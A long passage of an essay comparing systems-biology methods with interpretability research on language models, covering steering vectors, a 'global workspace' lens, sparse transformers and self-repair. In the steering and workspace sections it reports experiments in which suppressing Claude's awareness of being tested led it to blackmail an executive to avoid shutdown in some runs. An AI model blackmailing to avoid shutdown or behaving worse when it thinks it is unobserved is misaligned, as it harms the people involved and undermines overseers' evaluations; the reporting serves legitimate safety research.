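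$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \alpha(R - BA),$$

and the gap between $A$ and $R/B$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\alpha Bt}$. Doubling $B$ halves the time that adaptation takes, and it also halves the steady activity, but the return to that activity is still exact. In 1999, Alon, Surette and colleagues tested this by changing the amounts of the network's proteins in living *E. coli*. The steady behaviour and the adaptation time varied strongly. The precision of adaptation did not.

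This is a better result than anyone got from the bi-fan, whose behaviour depends on how strong its links are. But the equation no longer holds at high attractant levels, because a receptor has only a few sites for methyl groups and methylation cannot rise once they are full. Neumann and colleagues reported in 2014 that adaptation becomes less precise as attractant levels rise, and they attributed this to receptors running out of sites. The equation also doesn't explain why the bacteria can detect such small changes in concentration.

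Barkai and Leibler could ignore most of the chemistry only because biochemists had spent years working it out. Someone who knew only that bacteria adapt could have guessed that feedback was involved, but could not have known that methylation stores the running total or which enzymes to vary in an experiment.

### Predicting growth without rate constants

A bacterium's metabolism involves many hundreds of reactions, and nobody has measured the rate constants of most of them inside a living cell. *Flux balance analysis* does without them. Chemists know what each reaction consumes and produces. If a cell is growing steadily, it must make each internal substance as fast as it uses it, which gives

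$$S\mathbf{v} = 0,$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ lists the rates of all the reactions and $S$ records how many molecules of each substance each reaction makes or uses. Many sets of rates usually satisfy these equations. Researchers narrow them down by limiting how much food and oxygen the cell can take up, and by assuming that the cell uses whichever combination lets it grow fastest.

For example, a cell might take up 10 units of glucose, which it can respire or ferment. Respiring one unit of glucose uses 6 units of oxygen and yields 30 units of ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. Fermenting one needs no oxygen but yields only 2 units of ATP. If the cell respires $r$ units of glucose and ferments $f$, it should maximise its ATP production, $30r + 2f$, while keeping $r + f \le 10$ and $6r$ within the available oxygen.

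| Oxygen available | Glucose respired | Glucose fermented | ATP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 30 | 5 | 5 | 160 |
| 60 | 10 | 0 | 300 |

Below 60 units, each extra unit of oxygen lets the cell respire another sixth of a unit of glucose instead of fermenting it, which adds $28/6$, or about 4.7 ATP. Beyond 60 units, more oxygen adds no ATP. This prediction doesn't require knowing how fast any enzyme works. Full models use the same reasoning but maximise production of everything a new cell needs, such as amino acids and fats, in the right proportions.

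Ibarra, Edwards and Palsson tested the method in *Escherichia coli K-12 undergoes adaptive evolution to achieve in silico predicted optimal growth* (2002). At first, the bacteria grew more slowly on glycerol than the model's predicted optimum. The researchers kept them on glycerol for 40 days, about 700 generations, so that faster-growing mutants could take over. The growth rate rose to the predicted optimum, and did so again when they repeated the experiment.

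The prediction is impressive because they made it in advance. But the assumption of optimal growth also lets a modeller blame any shortfall on incomplete evolution. Ibarra and colleagues tested that explanation by letting the bacteria evolve, but few studies do. Schuetz, Kuepfer and Sauer compared 11 possible goals in 2007 and found that none of them predicted *E. coli*'s reaction rates under all conditions. Fast-growing *E. coli* also wastes some of its glucose by turning it into acetate even when oxygen is plentiful, which cannot happen in the small case above. In 2015, Basan and colleagues attributed this to respiration needing more enzyme protein than fermentation to produce energy at the same rate. The basic balances leave out this requirement.

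As with chemotaxis, the method depends on knowing the parts. Biochemists obtained the figures of 30 and 2 by tracing the two pathways step by step, and a model of the whole bacterium needs the same information for every reaction. If one reaction is missing, the model may predict that the cell cannot grow.

### The claim that networks are scale-free

Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert made a much more general claim in 1999. They proposed that many large networks, including the web and the network of actors who have appeared in the same films, are *scale-free*, meaning that the share of nodes with $k$ links follows a power law,

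$$P(k) \propto k^{-\gamma}.$$

If $\gamma = 2$, nodes with 10 links are 100 times rarer than nodes with one, and nodes with 100 links are 100 times rarer again. Such a network has no typical number of links per node, and a few hubs have far more than the rest. Barabási and Albert showed that this pattern arises when a network grows and new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links.

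Hawoong Jeong and colleagues soon reported the pattern in the metabolic networks of 43 organisms and in the protein interactions of yeast. In yeast, deleting a protein with more than 15 known partners was lethal about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for proteins with five or fewer. They concluded that hubs hold the network together, so a cell can survive the loss of most proteins but often not the loss of a hub.

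Early evidence for power laws often came from plotting the counts on logarithmic axes and seeing a roughly straight line, but other distributions can look nearly straight too. Broido and Clauset, in *Scale-free networks are rare* (2019), used stricter statistical tests on nearly 1,000 networks from biology, technology and social life. Only about 4 per cent met their strictest criteria, including a few biological ones. For most networks, a log-normal distribution fitted as well as a power law or better. Voitalov and colleagues replied the same year that a power law should have to hold only approximately, and only among the nodes with the most links, a definition by which scale-free networks are not rare.

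Settling this argument would still not tell biologists much about cells. To count motifs, Alon's group used randomised networks that keep each node's number of links but scramble its partners. A cell wired like that would almost certainly die despite having the same distribution of links as a real one, so the distribution can't be what explains how the cell works. Even the association between hubs and lethal deletions seems to have another cause. Zotenko and colleagues found in 2008 that hubs tend to be essential because many belong to densely connected groups of proteins that carry out an essential function together. They had to look at what the proteins do to see this. Biologists also can't raise or lower a power law in a living cell to see what happens, as Alon and colleagues could with the proteins in Barkai and Leibler's equation.

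### Finding a direction and using it

Representation engineering is the approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend in place of studying neurons and circuits. Zou, Phan and colleagues, including Hendrycks, introduced it in *Representation Engineering* (2023), which presented it as a top-down approach to understanding AI systems. A researcher first writes pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, for instance by telling the model either to be honest or to lie. In the simplest version, the researcher records the activations $h$ at one layer and averages the differences:

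$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right).$$

The result is a direction $v$ for the concept. The researcher can read the concept in a new text by measuring how far the activations extend along $v$, and can steer the model by replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ and trying different strengths $\alpha$.

In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported finding directions for honesty, emotions and the pursuit of power, among others, and that adding the honesty direction made models more truthful. In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott list later uses, such as making models forget dangerous knowledge and resist attempts to trick them. They argue that developers can make models safer by engineering at this level, without a mechanistic account.

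Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024) then tested how reliable steering is in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, and found that its effect varied greatly from one input to the next. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), which reviews their work, reports that steering had the opposite of the intended effect for a significant share of inputs. This was partly because the models favoured certain answers, such as "A" over "B", whatever the question. Behaviours that were easy to steer in one of the two models were mostly easy to steer in the other, so success depended more on the dataset than on the model. Steering also carried over to new prompts best when it was least needed, because the model already tended to behave in the desired way.

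Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for a way to predict when steering would work. They tried seven types of prompt. All of them worked on average, but each often produced the opposite effect on individual inputs, and the resulting directions often differed from one another. Steering worked better when the differences $h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}$ pointed the same way. If two pairs of prompts both give the difference (2, 0), their average matches both exactly. If one gives (2, 0) and the other (0, 2), the average is (1, 1), which lies at 45 degrees to each. Braun and colleagues concluded that steering is unreliable when the model doesn't represent the behaviour by a coherent direction. This is useful because a researcher can check it before steering, but it is a correlation, whereas Barkai and Leibler could derive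 the conditions for exact adaptation from their mechanism.

The best-known practical success is still the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its awareness of being tested. Researchers raised measured misalignment from 0 to about 8 per cent this way, without tracing a circuit. The 8 per cent figure depends on how strongly they steered and on what else the steering direction affects, so it isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

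### A workspace-like structure in language models

Steering requires a researcher to choose the concept in advance. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic have since developed a way to list the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, which they describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They started from a neuroscience theory that most of the brain's work happens in specialised processes outside awareness, and that information becomes conscious when a shared "global workspace" makes it available to all of them. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), gives posture and breathing as examples of what these unconscious processes handle. The researchers asked whether language models have a similar workspace, and took no position on whether models have experiences.

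Their tool is the *Jacobian lens*. At each position in a text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers $h$ that every layer reads and adds to. The researchers calculated how a tiny change to this list at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the list at the final layer, both there and at later positions $t'$. They averaged the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

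Another matrix, $W_U$, converts the final list into a score for every token. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is therefore a direction at layer $\ell$ that makes one token more likely, now or later, on average across many contexts. The researchers use the term *J-space* for everything that can be built by combining a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is prompted for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the direction for "spider" is active in its middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing that direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Swaps of this kind produced the intended new answer in 70 per cent of 50 similar prompts. Swapping the hidden concept worked in earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before the number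 of legs, and that the "spider" direction does not simply contain some of "8".

The researchers also tested whether directions found by other methods would work just as well. They found a direction for each hidden concept by averaging activations over prompts that imply it, then split that direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside typically accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance.

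| What the researchers swapped, in 90 prompts | Answers that changed as intended |
|---|---|
| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside it | 28% |
| The part outside it, with the concept's J-space activity held fixed | 6% |

The J-space matters for some tasks and not for others. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then said the language was French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. The researchers also removed the ten most active J-space directions at each position, across a wide band of layers. The model could still classify sentences and find answers in a text, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. With those directions removed, it did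 much better on mathematics problems if it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

The J-space accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activations at every layer. Many network-wide methods summarise a network by whatever varies most, and such a method could easily have missed the J-space.

### Objections to the workspace claim

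Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to study a model's awareness of being tested. They placed Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. They then removed the directions for 28 tokens such as "fake" and "scenario". The model wrote that the situation was a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

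Neel Nanda doubts that this result is as clear as it looks. His comments appear alongside those of Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited. Removing the direction for a word also makes the model less likely to write that word, and not having written that the scenario is a test may itself change what the model does next. Nanda still expects some real effect, because the model never attempted blackmail before the ablation, even in the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention a test. If not mentioning the test were enough to produce blackmail at the 7 per cent rate seen after the ablation, about four of those runs should have included it. This counts against the simple explanation, but only weakly, because the expected number is so small.

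Nanda and two junior colleagues also tried to reproduce the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The results on concepts shared between languages replicated. On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the hidden concept, so those swaps did not show that the model reasons in steps. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks this could be because his team made mistakes or because the model is less capable. He is still convinced that models have some kind of working memory and that the lens gives partial access to it.

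Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the workspace theory of the brain, call the work a landmark but list several differences between the J-space and the brain's workspace. They expect the brain's workspace to rely on dedicated neurons with long connections, and loops of activity sustain its contents. The J-space consists of directions in the same units that do everything else, and information passes through the layers only once for each token. The J-space can also hold about 25 active directions, while human working memory is usually estimated to hold three or four items. However, many of the 25 seem to be facets of a single idea.

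Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, raise what seems the most serious objection. They accept that certain representations are available for both report and reasoning, but argue that a workspace should be a single system, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The J-space could be a collection of directions that became influential for unrelated reasons. The lens selects directions by their effect on future words, so it would tend to find influential ones whether or not they belong to a single system.

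Gurnee and colleagues admit that they don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space and can't predict which tasks will need it. The lens also handles only concepts that a single token can name. They warn that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might bypass the J-space, so someone monitoring only the J-space would miss it.

Their clearest evidence for a shared mechanism comes from individual attention heads. They searched the middle layers for heads that copy J-space directions from one position to another especially strongly and faithfully, and switched off the top 1 per cent. When they planted a concept in the model's activations and asked the model what it noticed, it named the concept 9 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent with those heads on. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers did not lower the rate.

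## Are evolved and trained systems built from separable parts?

Biologists could explain lambda's switch partly because only a few molecules are involved and the rest of the cell has little effect on them. Bottom-up explanation works best on systems like this, whose parts researchers can study separately and then put back together. Biologists have argued for decades about whether evolution tends to produce such parts, and have tested the idea by evolving artificial networks on computers. Some of the pressures that produced separable parts in those experiments have counterparts in neural network training.

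### The watchmakers and the tinkerer

Herbert Simon, who studied organisations and human reasoning, argued that evolved systems will usually consist of subsystems, which in turn consist of smaller subsystems. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he told a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who make watches of 1,000 parts each and have to stop work to answer the phone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch, so an interruption undoes only the unit he is working on.

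If there is a probability $p$ of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part, then completing an assembly of $n$ parts takes him on average

$$\frac{(1-p)^{-n}-1}{p}$$

attempts to add a part. With $p = 0.01$, Tempus needs about 2.3 million attempts per watch. Hora must complete 111 assemblies of ten, at 10.6 attempts each, which comes to about 1,170. Tempus therefore takes about 2,000 times as long. (Simon's rougher calculation gave 4,000.) Simon did not take the number seriously, but he concluded that the time a complex form needs to evolve depends critically on how many stable intermediate forms there are.

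Simon called the resulting systems *nearly decomposable* because the interactions between their subsystems are weak but not negligible. One of his examples is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided by thin partitions into cubicles. Temperatures even out within a room long before they even out between rooms. We can therefore study one room by itself to predict its temperatures over the next few minutes, and we need only each room's average temperature to predict the next few days. Simon suspected that we would largely fail to understand complex systems without this structure, because we would have to follow every interaction at once. He also remarked that a person can be both a reductionist in principle and a "pragmatic holist", which is close to Hendrycks and Hiscott's position.

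François Jacob, who had worked out the lac operon with Monod, described evolution as a less orderly process. An engineer works from a plan, with materials and tools made for the job. *Evolution and Tinkering* (Jacob, 1977) compares natural selection to a tinkerer who makes something usable out of string, bits of wood and old cardboard. In one of Jacob's examples, quoted in Edge's *What Scientific Term or Concept Ought to Be More Widely Known?* (2017), the tinkerer turns a broken chair into a radio cabinet.

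Both accounts involve separable parts, since a tinkerer can reuse a bicycle wheel only if it comes off the bicycle. But each of Hora's units has one job, while a part that evolution has reused may have several, in which case removing it would disturb things that seem unrelated. Jacob also held that a system's properties can be explained by its components but not deduced from them. He thought molecular biology had explained heredity so well because biologists studied the molecules and the whole bacterial cell at the same time, so its success doesn't clearly favor either a bottom-up or a top-down approach.

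### Measuring modularity

Much of biology appears to have separable parts. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) reviews evidence that many proteins consist of nearly independent modules that evolution can exchange, and that gene and metabolic networks also contain modules.

To compare networks, researchers need a measure of *modularity*, the degree to which a network divides into groups with many links inside and few between them. The physicist Mark Newman proposed the one they use most:

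$$Q = \sum_s \left[\frac{l_s}{L} - \left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $L$ is the number of links in the network, $l_s$ is the number inside group $s$, and $d_s$ is the number of link ends attached to the group's nodes. The first term is the share of links that fall inside the group. The second is the share expected if the same link ends were joined at random.

Suppose one link joins two triangles. There are seven links, three inside each triangle, and each triangle has seven of the 14 link ends. So

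$$Q = 2\left(\frac{3}{7} - \frac{1}{4}\right) \approx 0.36.$$

Putting all six nodes in one group gives a $Q$ of 0, and separating a single corner from the other five nodes gives −0.04. A network's modularity is the highest $Q$ that any division achieves. Searching for that division can produce a fairly high $Q$ by chance even in a random network, so a measured value needs a random baseline, as a motif count does. $Q$ also depends only on the links, so it can't show whether a group of nodes does anything in particular.

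### Circuits that evolve under changing goals

Computer simulations of evolution usually produce tangled networks. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* gives two reasons. Tangled solutions are far more numerous than modular ones, and they usually perform slightly better. Even if the simulation starts from a modular network, some extra connection between the modules nearly always improves it, and the modules soon disappear.

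Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found a way around this in 2005. They evolved circuits made of NAND gates, which output 0 only if both inputs are 1. Each circuit had four inputs, and one goal was to compute

$$(x \neq y)\ \text{AND}\ (z \neq w).$$

The computer mutated and recombined a population of circuits, making more copies of those that gave more right answers. With this fixed goal, the circuits evolved to do the task, but Kashtan and Alon could not divide them into parts that each did a recognisable piece of it.

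They then switched the goal every 20 generations between this one and a second,

$$(x \neq y)\ \text{OR}\ (z \neq w).$$

Now the circuits evolved one module that compared $x$ with $y$, another that compared $z$ with $w$, and a few gates that combined the results. After each switch, evolution had to change only the last few gates, so the population adapted within a few generations. Modules decayed once the goal stopped changing, and switching between goals with no shared subproblems did not generally produce them, which suggests that they arose from switching between goals that shared subproblems. Kashtan and Alon got similar results with small neural networks that had to recognise patterns.

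It is less clear how often goals like these occur in nature. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* tested the idea in living species and found that bacteria whose environments change more often tend to have more modular metabolic networks, though this is only a correlation. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* simulated hosts and parasites with alternating targets and found no increase in modularity under any settings, even when only half of the target changed.

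*Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes a different cause of modularity. An animal's cells share one set of genes but must activate them in different patterns, such as in skin and muscle. If evolution adds a new pattern while preserving the old ones, modules help by keeping the patterns from interfering with each other. This explanation doesn't require goals to change back and forth. In related simulations, *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity in gene regulatory networks* found that selecting for a second pattern increased modularity more in networks with fewer connections.

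### A cost on connections

Modules might also evolve without any benefit from being modular. Nerve fibres take energy and material to build and maintain, so natural selection should favour brains with less wiring. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested whether this pressure alone would produce modules. They evolved small networks that took eight pixels as input and indicated whether there was an object on both the left half and the right half. They selected one set of networks only for accuracy and another also for a low total squared length of connections, which counted in only a quarter of the comparisons between networks. They ran each experiment 50 times, with 25,000 generations per run.

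| Median result, unless stated | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity ($Q$) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt when "both halves" became "either half" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt to the opposite change | 222.5 | 12 |

(For the last two rows, Clune and colleagues used only networks that had already reached perfect accuracy.)

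To see why this happened, they searched for the most accurate network at each combination of total connection length and modularity. Perfect networks existed almost everywhere, so selection for accuracy alone did not favor modular ones. But the accurate networks with the lowest total connection length were all highly modular. Penalizing the number of connections instead of their length worked about as well. Making mutations ten times more likely to remove a connection than to add one did not work, so modularity required selection against connections, not just frequent deletions.

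The connection cost also raised modularity on a task that doesn't divide into left and right, though by less. Modules in a network's wiring therefore don't prove that its task has separate parts. Three years later, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues confirmed in *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* (2016) that connection costs produce modules, and found that they also produce modules within modules, as in Hora's watches. Clune and Mouret worked on both papers, but another group had already found the same effect of connection costs when optimising the layout of computer chips.

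Whether modules evolve also depends on how mutations change a network. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* compared mutations that add a random number to the strength of an interaction with mutations that multiply the strength by a random number. Multiplying a value near zero leaves it near zero, so weak interactions stay weak and the network becomes sparse. When the goal was modular, mutations that multiplied produced modules even though the goal never changed, while mutations that added did not.

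### Clusters and reuse in trained networks

In 2021, Filan and colleagues looked for modules in trained networks. They treated neurons as nodes and the sizes of the weights as the strengths of links, then used an algorithm to find groups with strong links within them and weak links between them. Trained networks usually divided into such groups better than networks with random weights. Many also divided better than copies of themselves with the weights shuffled, so the mix of large and small weights could not explain all of the effect. This is evidence about how the networks are wired, and it does not show what the groups do.

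Csordás and colleagues asked about function in the same year. They froze a trained network's weights and trained a mask that kept only the weights needed for one subtask. Networks tended to use different weights for different operations, such as addition and multiplication, but they mostly failed to reuse weights when the same operation applied to different inputs. For example, a network that had to add two separate pairs of numbers learned addition more or less separately for each pair.

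These were small networks, and language models do reuse parts. Merullo and colleagues found that a version of GPT-2 uses some of the same attention heads for two different tasks. But an attention head applies the same weights at every position in a text, so the architecture already provides some of the reuse that Csordás and colleagues looked for.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training produces badly organised networks even when their outputs are perfect. They call a representation *fractured* if a network has several disconnected mechanisms for what should be one concept, and *entangled* if changing one thing also changes others that should be independent of it. They compare such networks to spaghetti code.

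Kumar and colleagues draw their main evidence from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network generated each picture by taking the coordinates of each pixel and giving its colour. A visitor saw 15 pictures, chose one or more as parents, and got mutated offspring to choose from. Someone bred a picture of a skull this way. Kumar and colleagues then trained a network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull using gradient descent, the usual method. The two pictures are practically identical.

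Because a network's only inputs are the coordinates of a pixel, each neuron's behaviour can also be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output. Changing certain single weights in the bred network opens the mouth or makes the skull wink, whereas changing any single weight in the trained network distorts the picture in no meaningful way. The researchers also changed random combinations of weights, in case the trained network was orderly along directions other than single weights, and found the same contrast.

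The comparison shows that identical behaviour doesn't imply similar internals. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) puts this in causal terms, noting that two representations can agree on every observation and still respond differently to interventions. The cause of the difference between the bred and trained networks is harder to determine. Picbreeder had no fixed goal, and its users often changed their minds, for instance when an egg began to look like a teapot. This resembles Kashtan and Alon's changing goals. But the bred network also grew from a smaller one, and people chose it from among mutants over many generations. Lines whose mutations produced sensible pictures had more chances to continue, so selection favoured networks that respond well to changes in their weights. The researchers then measured this same property. The trained network was trained only to reproduce one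 picture, and nothing in that process rewarded an orderly response to mutation.

The paper's first example from a language model is GPT-3, from 2020, which answered 9 in all three trials when asked for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers. With the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese, it answered 10 in all three. We would expect this if the model used different mechanisms to add different things. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such signs fade in larger models, but argue that the fracture may remain underneath. That is possible, but then only evidence from inside a model can support the claim. The J-space experiments on Claude provide a little evidence of this kind, because the swap that changed which language the model named did not change the language it wrote in. The model therefore seems to represent the language of a text in at least two partly separate ways.

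### Training with few connections

If penalizing connections produces modules in evolved networks, a similar penalty might make a language model easier to separate into parts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code with most weights forced to zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

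Researchers tested sparse and dense models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes, called a circuit, that could still do the task when every other node was fixed at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit's nodes severely impaired performance on the task. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies that record to the place where the text must close.

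Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head signals a nested list if the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. One opening bracket in ten tokens gives 0.1, which is below the threshold, and two give 0.2, which is above it. But two in 40 tokens give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would treat long nested lists as flat, and their test confirmed it. Dense models of similar ability made the same error, which is some evidence that they use a similar method.

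A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match frontier models. Penalizing connections made Clune and colleagues' networks more accurate, perhaps because evolution had fewer connections to get right. In contrast, Gao and colleagues' models became worse at predicting code when they were made sparser with the total number of weights held fixed. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights were more capable and had smaller circuits, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. More complex tasks still involved nodes that did several jobs.

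They propose two ways to extend this work to models that people actually use. The first is to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and look for patterns that recur in larger dense models. The second is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with learned maps between their activations. In a first test of the second method, they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and mapped the change to the dense model, which then became much more likely to use the other mark. The same procedure worked less well on a second task.

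Later work suggests the explanations can extend to individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested a matched sparse and dense pair trained on simple stories, a small dense model from the Pythia family, and one of Gao and colleagues' models. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models can be interpreted individually, but that this is not true of the dense models.

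### Similar pressures in ordinary training

The usual penalty on weights, *weight decay*, resembles a connection cost but penalises the sum of the squared weights. Suppose two neurons carry the same signal and a third must receive it. A single connection with a weight of 1 adds 1 to the penalty. Two connections with weights of ½ deliver the same signal but add only ¼ each, or ½ in total. Weight decay therefore favours two connections where a fixed penalty per connection would favour one.

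In 2023, Liu, Gan and Tegmark imitated biology more closely by giving each neuron a position in space, penalizing connections by length, and letting neurons swap places to shorten them. On simple tasks, such as computing a formula, gradient descent then produced networks with visible modules. Achterberg and colleagues reported the same year that a similar penalty made small recurrent networks more modular and gave them other features of brains. Together with Gao and colleagues' results, this is good evidence that penalizing connections makes trained networks more modular, as it does evolved ones, though only in small models.

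Changing goals have a less obvious counterpart in language models. The training text covers many subjects that share subproblems such as grammar and arithmetic. But training mixes the subjects together and changes the weights only slightly at each step, so the model in effect has one fixed goal of predicting all the text, whereas Kashtan and Alon's populations had 20 generations to adapt before each switch. Training a model on one task after another comes closer, but developers usually avoid this because the model tends to forget earlier tasks. The specialisation hypothesis seems a better match, since one set of weights must produce different behaviour in different contexts. No published experiment seems to have tested either idea in a large language model. Gradient descent also changes weights by addition, like the mutations that failed to produce modules, although the size of each change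 depends on the other weights.

Jacob thought that the more complex an object is, the more it depends on its history. Biologists cannot rerun the evolution of yeast, but AI researchers can retrain a model with one pressure altered. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network's architecture, data, objective and weight-update rule are all known exactly. The main obstacle to such tests is the expense of training.

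### Missing genes and ablated layers

Removing a system's parts one at a time can give a misleading picture of what they do, even if the parts are separable. In 2002, Giaever and colleagues described a collection of yeast strains, each missing one gene, that covered nearly all of the organism's genes. Fewer than one in five genes were essential for growth in a rich medium. Sometimes a second gene can do the missing gene's work, and sometimes the gene matters only in conditions the laboratory did not provide. Hillenmeyer and colleagues grew the strains in hundreds of conditions and reported in 2008 that 97 per cent of the deletions impaired growth in at least one of them.

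Deleting two genes at once reveals backups that single deletions miss. Costanzo and colleagues made more than 23 million double mutants of yeast. In 2016 they reported about 550,000 pairs of genes whose joint loss did more harm than expected from the effects of losing each gene alone.

Language models behave similarly. McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2023 that when they ablated one attention layer of a model, a later layer often changed its output and partly compensated. They called this the Hydra effect, and others call it *self-repair*. Earlier work on GPT-2's indirect-object circuit had found an example. Removing the heads that normally supply the name caused other heads, which had contributed little, to take over. In both cases, someone who looked only at the final answer would underestimate how much the ablated part normally contributes.

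Some of this repair requires no backup part. Before a transformer outputs a word, it divides its final activations by their overall size. Suppose one head contributes 6 towards the right answer, the other components contribute 6, and the overall size is 10. The score is 12/10, or 1.2. If removing the head left the overall size unchanged, the score would fall by 0.6. But if the size also falls, to 8, the new score is 6/8, or 0.75, a fall of only 0.45. Rushing and Nanda found in 2024 that this effect can make up for as much as 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution. They traced another part of the repair to neurons that normally lower the right answer's score and lower it less when the head is removed. Overall, the repair was incomplete and varied greatly from one text to the next.

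Training probably did not build self-repair as a protection against damage, since McGrath and colleagues found the effect in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. A cell's ancestors, by contrast, lived with broken genes for billions of years, so its backup genes could have evolved as protection, although some may be left over from gene duplication.

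Interpretability researchers can also measure compensation more directly than geneticists can. They can remove a head's contribution to the final output while holding every other component at its original value, then remove the head normally and let later layers respond. The difference between the two effects measures the compensation. This works for one head or a few. A computer can quickly test all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, but there are far too many larger groups to test them all. Gao and colleagues' sparse models may be easier to study in this respect too, since removing a circuit's few nodes did enough damage to show that nothing else in the model could fully replace them.

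## Simulating a whole cell

Deleting genes shows which ones a cell needs, but not how they work together. A harder test is to put everything biologists know about a cell into a computer program and see whether the program behaves like the cell. Several groups have done this for very small bacteria.

Their results are easier to judge if we separate simulating, predicting and understanding. Simulating a system means reproducing its behaviour step by step from a description of its parts. Predicting means saying correctly, by any method, what the system will do in a case nobody has tried. Understanding, in the sense that matters for interpretability, requires a description short enough for a person to reason with.

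### One bacterium in 28 pieces

*Mycoplasma genitalium*, a parasite of the human urogenital tract, has only 525 genes. In *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype*, Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues (2012) described a program that covers every gene whose function biologists knew or could infer. The program draws on more than 900 publications and contains over 1,900 measured quantities. Its code runs to nearly 3,000 pages, according to *Multi-scale models of whole cells*, a 2023 review.

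No single kind of mathematics suits everything a cell does, so Karr and colleagues divided its work into 28 processes and modelled each separately. They used flux balance analysis for metabolism and treated the breakdown of RNA and proteins as random. For example, a molecule that lasts 300 seconds on average has roughly a 1 in 300 chance of breaking down in any given second.

The submodels communicate through 16 shared variables, which record such things as the number of copies of each molecule, the state of the chromosome and the shape of the cell. If $x_t$ stands for all of these at second $t$, and $\Delta_k$ is the change that submodel $k$ calculates, each step is in outline

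$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \sum_{k=1}^{28} \Delta_k(x_t).$$

The program first divides scarce materials among the submodels. If protein synthesis needs 60 units of some fuel, RNA synthesis needs 90 and the cell has 100, a proportional split would give them 40 and 60. Each submodel then runs independently for one second, the program updates the shared variables, and the cycle repeats thousands of times until the cell divides. This is reasonable only if the cell is nearly decomposable in Herbert Simon's sense, so that the processes barely affect one another within a second.

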